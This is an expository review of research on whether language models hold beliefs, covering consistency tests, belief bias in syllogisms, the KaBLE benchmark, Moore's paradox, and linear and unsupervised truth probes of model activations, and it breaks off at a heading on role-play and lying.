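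A belief about pigs would be different, because the prompt "Do pigs have wings?" supplies no evidence, so the answer has to come from what the model learned in training. Smolin and Wilder's test of whether models use evidence consistently gives some reason to expect them to use stored facts consistently too. But many models failed to use a stored fact when answering the car wash question, which is a reason for caution.

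### Beliefs that change during reasoning

If a model forms its belief while reasoning, two conversations that start with the same question could end with different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability. With 30 cases in each area, this gave 750 answers per model per area.

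Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The choice of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. In one game of Werewolf, for example, a line of reasoning that dwelt on a player's evasive remarks could leave the model more suspicious than one that dwelt on the player's votes. (The example is invented, but the models did read such transcripts.)

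They also checked whether these differences carried over into choices. A model's probability judgments predicted its decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, sometimes by a large margin. Judgments made after different reasoning still predicted decisions to some extent, presumably because both conversations used the same network and the same facts.

So it makes sense to attribute some beliefs to the model in general and others to the model in a particular conversation. If a model gives contradictory answers about a Werewolf player in two conversations, both may be sincere, because it reached a separate conclusion in each. That explanation is much less plausible for contradictory answers about whether pigs have wings, since hardly any reasonable line of thought leads to the conclusion that they do.

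### When choices ignore the stated belief

Other experiments found that even highly capable models can make choices that do not match the probabilities they state. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models to predict which way a market would move when this was impossible to predict. The models committed to a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% of the time when they also saw an elaborate display of market data, though their stated probabilities hardly changed. In another comparison, real market data raised the rate at which models committed to a prediction from 24.5% to 37.6%, and a display of entirely made-up numbers raised it to 36.8%.

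In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the display seems to have raised α and left z unchanged. People do something similar when they buy shares because a chart looks professional, even though, if asked, they would admit that the price is as likely to fall as to rise. We would still say they believe this and acted against that belief. But a model that often acted this way would be harder to describe as having beliefs, because they would explain less of its behavior.

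*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites similar results from betting, tool use and conversations in which a user challenges the model's answer, but not all studies find this. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models judge answers to mathematics and logic questions and bet an imaginary currency on their judgments. The judgments were right about 99% of the time when the models bet at least 40,000 coins and about 74% of the time when they bet under 1,000, so the size of a bet was a good guide to whether the judgment was correct.

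Models could work out the answers to Todasco's questions, but Aggarwal's questions had no answers to work out, and Aggarwal varied only how much the prompt looked like an invitation to act. A single decision is therefore poor evidence of what a model believes unless researchers have varied the parts of the prompt that should not affect the decision.

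## Reasoning from false premises and about false beliefs

Another way to test whether a model believes a fact is to ask it to ignore that fact. *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals* (Kumaraguru, 2026) uses this argument: all pigs are animals, and all animals are birds, so all pigs are birds. The argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were true, even though the second premise and the conclusion are in fact false. Anyone who calls it invalid has probably let their knowledge of pigs interfere with their reasoning.

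### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and several Llama models, on problems of this kind. They told the models to consider only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Across six datasets, the models got 72% of the valid items right when the conclusion agreed with the facts and 58% when it conflicted with them.

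The researchers wrote one of the datasets, CounterLogic, themselves. They made its 1,800 items by putting nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, into nine patterns of argument. Half of the items are valid and half agree with the facts, so a model can't do well just by judging whether the conclusion is true.

The 14-point average covers very different results. On CounterLogic, the gap works out at only about 4 points, although it exceeded 30 for some patterns with negation, such as "p or q; not p; so q". The largest overall gap, 27 points, was on simple two-premise arguments from an older dataset, where GPT-4o fell from 97% to 76% and a small Qwen model from 88% to 28%. The first version of the paper, *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (2025), gave 27% as the average drop for all six.

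Two models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. On the simple arguments, o3-mini scored 90% whether or not the conclusion was true, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored only one point lower when it was false. But on FOLIO, a set of longer problems told as stories, o3-mini still fell from 91% to 76% when the conclusion conflicted with the facts. That drop is harder to interpret because language models decided which conclusions conflicted with the facts, and those problems may also have been harder for other reasons.

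A pair of questions shows the interference more directly. A small DeepSeek model read that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but the model answered that there were no such cars. When the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles" in the question, which made the conclusion true, the model answered correctly.

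As a remedy, Joishy and colleagues tried asking the model first whether the conclusion was factually correct, and then whether it followed from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. GPT-4o's score on simple arguments with false conclusions rose from 76% to almost 100%, but the smallest Llama model got worse on the simple arguments. Putting both questions into a single prompt didn't help.

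Joishy and colleagues think the models can do the logic but have trouble suppressing what they know, and that stating the fact first helps them keep it separate from the logic. Some models may instead have treated "does the conclusion follow?" partly as a question about truth, and the extra question may have removed that ambiguity. But in that case the single prompt should have helped too.

### The same bias in people

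People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and to reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias and have documented it since at least the 1980s. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of each. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, because things other than flowers also need water. "All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid.

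In one study, 14 models were given 160 arguments, and 12 of the models did better when logic and common sense agreed. The average difference was 10.8 points. It was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 points for the weaker ones.

The larger figures may not be due to belief bias alone, because some of the weaker models may just have been too ready to reject arguments. Three quarters of the conclusions counted as unbelievable, including all those made of nonsense words. The paper's totals imply that a model that rejected every argument would score 78% when logic and common sense agreed and 26% when they didn't.

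In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured how the truth of a conclusion affects whether models judge an argument valid. They used equal numbers of true and false conclusions and measured the effect separately for valid and invalid arguments. Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged all the valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 61% of those with false conclusions. That rose to 93% when it reasoned step by step. A newer model, Qwen3-14B, showed almost no bias when it reasoned step by step.

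An influential theory attributes belief bias in people to quick, intuitive judgments, which slower thinking can correct. The models improve with reasoning, which fits that pattern, though the cause could be quite different in a network.

### A known fact or an unlikely sentence

A model might reject an argument that reaches the false conclusion "All pigs are birds" because that sentence is improbable as text, even if the model has no information about pigs.

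Nonsense words partly test whether models struggle with false premises only because the sentences are improbable. Joishy and colleagues replaced words such as "cat" with strings such as "nsjf". They found that models did better on the resulting arguments than on ones that conflicted with the facts, but worse than on ones that agreed with them. A sentence about nsjfs is surely at least as improbable as one about pigs being birds, so if improbability were the whole problem, the nonsense arguments should have been at least as hard as the ones that conflicted with the facts.

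Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. They compared the average activations when a model called a sentence true with those when it called one false, and did the same for "valid" and "invalid". The two differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the difference for truth to the activations while a model judged an argument often changed whether the model called the argument valid. Models in which the two directions were more similar also showed more bias.

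This suggests that the models confuse truth with validity, but they may be responding to how familiar a sentence is rather than whether it is true. The true sentences in the experiment, such as "Some dogs are canines", are probably also more likely to appear in text than the false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". To separate the two, researchers would need true sentences that people rarely write and false ones that people often repeat. If a model were less likely to accept a valid argument when it contained a popular myth, the model would be responding to the myth's falsehood rather than its unfamiliarity.

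Even so, the interference is useful evidence, because information about pigs affects a task whose instructions said to ignore it. A habit of answering "no" to questions about pigs would not easily explain this, but an ordinary association between words might. A model that passes the test may believe the fact as firmly as one that fails, since people who are good at logic can judge the argument correctly without doubting that pigs are mammals.

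### Confirming what someone else believes

People also have to put a fact aside when they talk about someone else's false belief. Suppose a user says, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," and then asks whether they believe it. The answer is yes, even though cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis.

This is one of the 13 tasks in KaBLE, the benchmark that Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues introduced in *Belief in the Machine*. KaBLE applies each task to 1,000 sentences, half true and half altered to be false, which gives 13,000 questions. The version published in November 2025 covers 24 models.

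Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o confirmed that the user held a stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often corrected the user instead of saying whether they held the belief.

Models did much better when the false belief was someone else's. Given "James believes that p", newer models correctly confirmed a false belief 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% for "I believe that p". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that older models were 15.5% less accurate on other people's false beliefs than on their true ones, while models from GPT-4o onward were only 1.6% less accurate. For the user's own beliefs, the drop shrank only slightly,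 from 38.6% to 34.3%.

The newer models can evidently handle the idea that someone believes something false. Zou, quoted by Dolan, says the results suggest that models "do not have a good mental model of the users". A simpler explanation is that developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and the models do so even when users have asked something else, such as whether they hold the false belief they mentioned, which few users want to know.

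Changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" lowered accuracy. On false beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 63.6%, even though the scoring for this task also accepted "undeterminable" as an answer. Dolan takes this to suggest that models may rely on superficial patterns. But "really" also changes the question, since people mostly use it when they doubt that someone is sincere. Answering "no" is still a mistake, because the user has given no sign of insincerity, but it isn't an arbitrary response to an irrelevant word.

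The newest models in the test, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash, were well behind the leading models of late 2026. DeepSeek-R1's steep drop suggests that reasoning training, which largely solved the problem for simple arguments, doesn't solve it here.

### Having beliefs and understanding them

A model's score on KaBLE doesn't show whether it has beliefs. A toddler can believe that a ball is in a box, and look for it there, long before understanding the word "believe", so a model with beliefs could still score low. On the task that asks "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", the correct answer is always yes, so a one-line program that printed "yes" would get full marks without having any beliefs.

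Psychologists developed false-belief tasks for children. In a typical one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. According to the summary of earlier results in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), language models respond to what a character believes, but less reliably than people, and small changes to the story can make them fail. The study tested 41 models, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that larger models were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know.

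To follow Sally's mistake, a model must keep track of both where the marble is and where she thinks it is. The story supplies both locations, so a correct answer shows that the model can work with a description of a belief, but not that it takes anything about the world outside the story to be true.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

An ability to talk about beliefs could still affect how a model makes its own assertions. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true, since it often rains without someone knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half takes back what the first half implied.

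*Assertion and Belief*, from October 2026, tested whether models understand this, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. For each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", the researchers wrote three sentences spoken by a woman called Robin. These ended with "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that", and the self-contradictory "but it isn't".

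When asked whether Robin made sense, the models accepted the first kind of sentence most often, Moore's kind less often, and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order, and so did each individual model except Haiku with reasoning switched on. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often, so the models were probably not just recognizing a famous phrase.

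In another version of the situation, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense because she isn't asserting that the gate is closed. The models accepted the sentence more often than in the earlier version, by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 points with it off. For ordinary sentences, the increases were only 6 and 15 points, so most of the change came from Robin reading the words instead of asserting them.

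### Which rule the models apply

So far, the models seem to understand the link between assertion and belief. The rest of the study tested whether they worked it out by thinking about Robin. It used a standard theory of conversation, in which a listener interprets a sentence by considering when a speaker would say it:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here s is Robin's situation and u is what she says. P(s) is the probability of s before the listener hears u, S(u | s) is the probability that Robin would say u in s, and L(s | u) is the probability the listener should give s after hearing u. If Robin would never say u in some situation, S(u | s) is zero, so the listener should rule that situation out.

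The researchers described 12 situations involving a character named Robin and had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks frightening and she believes it is unsafe. Nearly all the models rated her likely to say it wasn't safe. Most of them seemed to assume that people assert what they believe, even when their evidence contradicts it.

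In a separate test, the models were told that Robin had said one of Moore's sentences, and they rated how likely each situation was. Many rated it possible that she was in a situation like the one on the skywalk, although they had just indicated that she would never say such a thing there. With reasoning on, the models made this error in 27% to 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family.

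The listeners may not have been wrong. The study counts the skywalk as a case where "It's safe, but I don't believe it" makes sense, because Robin has evidence that the skywalk is safe and is being honest about not believing it. The problem is that the models' two sets of answers are inconsistent with each other.

In 70% of the samples without a background story, the models' written reasoning gave Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief as the reason for rejecting the sentence. Haiku also did this in about half of its skywalk samples, where the sentence made sense. None of the samples contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could say. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its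 answer, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

A language model may know that speakers should assert only what they believe without following that rule, just as chatbots have known the rules of chess and still broken them. If a model writes that pigs have wings and a user asks whether it believes this, it may say "yes" regardless of what it believes about pigs, because it has learned to reject sentences like "Pigs have wings, but I don't believe it." Agreement between what a model asserts and what it says it believes is therefore weak evidence that it holds the belief.

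## Looking for beliefs inside the network

Any answer a model gives about its own beliefs is one more assertion, so researchers have tried to read what the model takes to be true from its activations instead. If this worked, someone could check whether a model represented "Pigs have wings" as false while writing it.

### How to build a truth probe

A network processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each list contains 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell what the numbers mean by looking at them, so researchers train a probe.

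To train a probe, researchers start with sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each sentence through the model, choose a layer and record the numbers that layer produces at the last word or the final period. The position matters because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so in "Pigs have wings" only the numbers for "wings" can reflect the whole sentence. They then adjust the probe, which receives only these numbers, until its outputs match the labels "true" and "false" as well as possible. Finally, they test it on a subject missing from the training sentences, since a probe might otherwise succeed by picking up some peculiarity of one subject.

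The simplest probes are linear:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

Here h is the list of activations for a sentence, minus their average over all sentences, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe's probability that the sentence is true is p. One way to choose w is to subtract the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones.

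Suppose a network had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 2) for false ones. Then w is (2, −1), and the overall average is (2, 1.5). If "Pigs have wings" produces (1.4, 2), then h is (−0.6, 0.5), w · h is −1.7, and p is about 0.15, so the probe classifies the sentence as false. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction, and true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

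In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an influential probe for Meta's OPT-6.7B model. As Levinstein and Herrmann describe it, the probe was a small neural network, so it could detect more complicated patterns than a single direction. The 6,084 training sentences covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results.

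Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a larger Meta model, and added a set of sentences about capital cities. Accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements at one layer to 97% for capitals. The capitals set overlapped heavily with the set about cities. Accuracy on claims about animals, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", was only 72% to 73%.

### Sentences that contain "not"

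These are the probes, already mentioned, that failed on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The detailed results cover three late layers of the network, and guessing would get about 50%:

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after further training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

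The further training included the ordinary versions of the test sentences and several hundred negated sentences on the other subject. A probe that had found a representation of truth should not have needed these examples.

A probe that ignored "not" completely would get about 18% on the negated scientific facts, because each of its correct answers would become wrong. The actual scores were between 18% and the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps the probes had mainly learned to detect whether the things mentioned in a sentence go together, as the earth and the sun do even when the sentence says "doesn't".

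### Training a probe without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to find knowledge in a model by training a probe without labels for which sentences are true. They relied on the fact that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for each version. It subtracts the average for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then adjusts the probe to make this penalty, or loss, as small as possible:

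L = [p(claim) − (1 − p(negation))]² + [the smaller of p(claim) and p(negation)]²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Pigs have four legs" and 0.2 to its negation. The first gap is 0.9 − (1 − 0.2) = 0.1, and its square is 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. The loss is the sum of the two squares, 0.05.

Both parts are necessary. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would score a perfect 0 on the first part but 0.25 on the second. A probe that gave 0 to everything would score a perfect 0 on the second part but 1, the worst possible score, on the first. To answer a question, the method averages p(claim) and 1 − p(negation), which gives 0.85 in the example.

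The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe that got everything backwards could score just as well. Burns and colleagues used the more accurate of the two readings, so accuracy could not fall below 50%.

The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for favoring one answer. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another test put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So UnifiedQA's activations still contained the information needed for the right answers when its outputs had become less reliable.

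The method was less accurate, at about 62%, on GPT-J, the only tested model with the same basic design as today's chatbots. LLaMA 30B also has this design. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to it, using plain sentences and their negations, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though the loss was very low.

They found out why by checking the probes' average outputs. At the last layer, a probe gave about 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. The loss is small because these outputs are close to 0 or 1 and add up to about 1, but they depend on whether the sentence contains a negation, not on whether it is true. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this but didn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that the method assumes knowledge will be the most prominent difference left after the subtraction,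 which may not be the case.

Even a successful probe of this kind wouldn't measure degrees of belief. If a model had a degree of belief of 0.6 in some claim, a probe that gave 0.6 to the claim and 0.4 to its negation would have a loss of 0.16. Giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead would reduce the loss to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe toward extreme values, whatever the model's degree of belief.

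### Something that only goes along with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann think that better data would not fully solve these problems. They compare truth probes to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The program may learn to recognize grass instead of cows, and call a cow on a beach a camel.

A photo of a cow on a beach can test whether an image classifier detects cows or just the grass they usually stand on. A similar test for truth is harder to find, because researchers can only label claims whose truth they already know. Nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to check online and present in textbooks, so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still score very well. Training the probe without labels doesn't help, because common beliefs are nearly as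 coherent as the truth, and a probe that detected them would also have a low loss.

A probe for truth and a probe for common belief would produce the same result for the claim about pigs. The distinction still matters, because a network could record what people think about pigs without treating it as true.

Using truth to look for belief is also a problem because a model can have false beliefs. If a model believes a false claim, whatever represents its beliefs should mark that claim as true. Training with correct labels treats a probe that detects this as mistaken and adjusts it to label the claim false, so the more false beliefs a model has, the more this training works against finding them.

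A probe might make accurate predictions from a model's activations without revealing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster does very well by predicting the opposite of whatever he says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they are not what he believes, and he buys shares based on his own opinion.

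### Evidence for a direction of truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) replied with cleaner data and a newer family of models, LLaMA-2, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used simple claims about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger, so the models very probably had the information. In the two larger models, the activations for true and false sentences of the same kind formed visibly separate groups when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

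They then tested whether a probe trained on one kind of sentence worked on another. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on sentences about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. The two kinds of sentence have little in common except that each can be true or false, so it is hard to explain the result by something specific to either subject.

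Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 in negated sentences about cities and −0.89 in negated translations. Probes trained to tell probable text from improbable text did worse than guessing on sentences of this kind. This partly answers the worry, left open by Bertolazzi and colleagues' work, that a model might respond to a sentence's familiarity rather than its truth.

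Negation remained a complication because directions for ordinary and negated sentences sometimes differed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it almost always rated true negated sentences as false and vice versa. By the middle layers, it handled both kinds well. The network apparently represents whether Paris and France go together before it takes "not" into account.

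This can't be the whole explanation for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes failed near the end of the network. They used an older model and messier sentences, and late layers may be a poor place to look. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probes were most accurate in the middle layers of every model it tested.

Poulis and colleagues also found claims for which the method fails. One was that exactly two cities in a list of five were in Germany. The model had the facts about each city, but it had to count the German ones to judge the claim. Truth directions for such claims appeared later in the network and were weaker. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and sometimes made probes work better on new kinds of factual claim. If a probe finds nothing, the model may still have the facts but not have worked out the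 answer.

Such a direction can help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so one false statement made others more likely. The model first memorized individual facts and then, over a much longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. This is a concrete example of truth becoming useful to a system trained only to predict text, as Levinstein and Herrmann had argued could happen.

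The strongest results on factual truth come from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They probed Llama-3.3-70B with claims that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. They measured success with AUROC, which works like the concordance index: it is the share of pairs of one true and one false claim that the probe ranks correctly. Every kind of claim scored above 0.95 with its own probe, and probes trained on one kind also worked well on the others. (They mostly failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, which raises the question of whose belief a probe detects.)

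The probes' success with fiction makes it harder to use them to read a model's beliefs. In this test, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" both count as true. A direction that marks both as true can't simply mean "this is how the real world is". It may mean something closer to "this is the right thing to say on this subject", and "pigs have wings" could be the right thing to say about a story in which they do. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for only one kind of claim, so a narrower representation of facts about the world may exist alongside the general one.

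Marks and Tegmark's reply answers part of the objection. Their probes detected more than probable text or particular subjects, and in larger models they worked on many negated sentences. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial claims can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief. Popular myths would be a better test because they are widely believed but false.

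### Answers that a model never gives

All these experiments gave models finished sentences to process. To find out whether a model knows something it fails to say, researchers have to compare its activations with its own answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They asked each model about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess, about who someone married, which company made a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each made of a correct and a wrong answer, in which the correct one had the higher score:

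K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

This avoids judging a model by one answer, but K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, all based on the probabilities the model gave to words. Two measured how likely the model was to produce the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third measured how likely the model was to call the answer correct when shown it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. They said the model had hidden knowledge if the internal score gave a higher K than any external score.

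One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0% | 98.0% | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 1.2% | 92.6% | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.065 |
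| BMW engines | No | about 0% | 24.5% | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 76.1% | 94.1% | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0% | about 0% | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although the probe put that answer first.

The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average its K was 40% higher, as it would be if the probe ranked 70% of the pairs correctly and an external score ranked 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was fairly good at recognizing correct answers when shown them. So some of the knowledge that seems hidden when a model has to produce an answer can be found by asking the model to check one.

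On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. On 7.2%, the model also gave that correct answer a probability below 1%. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answers missing from the samples.

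This experiment comes closest to showing a model that knows a fact and says something else. Gekhman and colleagues, like Calderon and colleagues, compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in that state will recognize the word when they hear it, and they aren't lying when they give the wrong one.

But Gekhman and colleagues' "perfect knowledge" of an answer requires only that the probe score it above the wrong answers. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being correct, slightly less than even, and K was still perfect because the other answers scored lower. A person in a quiz who thought one answer had a 46% chance of being right, and every alternative less than 10%, would choose it, but we might hesitate to say that they believed it.

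Some of the wrong answers were probably also invented names, so a probe could rank a real person above an invented one without the network having stored who married whom. The researchers made this less likely by using the model's own most frequent mistakes as wrong answers, since many of these, like "BMW", name real things. The models also answered immediately, and they might have given some of the hidden answers if they had reasoned first, as happened in Calderon and colleagues' test.

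*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for numbers. Linear models trained to read the activations from only a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models did in their answers, especially less common statistics. But the network may not have contained those estimates. A linear model could predict a region's unemployment rate by combining what the network represents about the region's industries and wages, even if the network doesn't represent the unemployment rate itself.

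### Probes on a model's mistakes

Detecting mistakes in a model's own answers is harder than telling simple true sentences from false ones, and the results are weaker. Servedio (2025) criticized earlier studies for relying on artificial statements, which may not resemble what models write. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a model's activations while answering contain information about whether the answer is correct, but a probe trained on one task worked only on others that called for similar skills.

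One problem is that correct answers may differ from wrong ones in superficial ways, such as length. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, controlled for this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to judge whether that word was appropriate. "True" followed half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer's length nor the added word helped by itself. The probe had to combine the added word with something in the activations that reflected whether the answer was right.

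The new probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others, using three small models. Their AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.74 on one test set and between 0.57 and 0.68 on the other. Ordinary probes did worse in five of the six tests. For Gemma, an ordinary probe did slightly better than the new one on the original trivia (0.77 against 0.76) but worse on the harder test set (0.54 against 0.65). So these models seem to carry some general information about whether their answers are right, though a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 ranks a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

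Much of this information is available without looking inside the network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with simple predictions based on the question's subject and difficulty. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. According to the study, a model has to represent whether it is going to refuse a question, because refusing is something it does, but it need not represent whether its answer matches the world. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output improved AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. On one of the two tasks, the output signals alone left little room for improvement.

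*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) may explain why probes miss so many mistakes. When a wrong answer came from something the model associated with the subject, the activations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and ordinary detectors failed. Wrong answers with no such association formed separate clusters and were easy to detect. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the result is true.

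These modest results don't count strongly against the idea that models have beliefs. Someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia feels the same as someone who correctly names Canberra. If models had false beliefs, their activations should look much the same for false and true beliefs. The results do count against using a probe as a lie detector, because when a probe labels a false answer as true, the probe may have failed or the model may have had the wrong information.

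### Information that a model may not use

If a probe works on new subjects, a simple formula can recover the truth of many claims from the model's activations. In a large model, such a probe would very likely classify an easy claim like "Pigs have wings" as false. That would be a reason to doubt that the model lacked the fact. It would also be better evidence than another "no" from the model, because the probe doesn't depend on the model's answers.

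But decoding can't show that the rest of the network uses the information in the same way. The stock forecaster's formula recovered accurate predictions from the uncle's advice, but the uncle never acted on them. Ying and colleagues found something similar in a smaller Llama model. They could use their general direction to read the truth of claims on every subject they tested, but pushing the activations along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Pushing along most of the narrower directions made it slightly better. So the model seems to rely more on the narrower directions, even though the general one looks most like a representation of truth itself.

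The same gap exists in the Volvo case. The probe found the right manufacturer in Gemma's activations, but the experiment doesn't show that this information affected what Gemma wrote, and Gemma called "BMW Group" correct as readily as "Volvo Buses". If a belief has to guide what its holder says and does, the hidden answer looks more like stored but unused information. To find out whether a model relies on a fact, researchers have to change the fact inside the network and see what else changes.

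## Role-play, lying and whose belief it is

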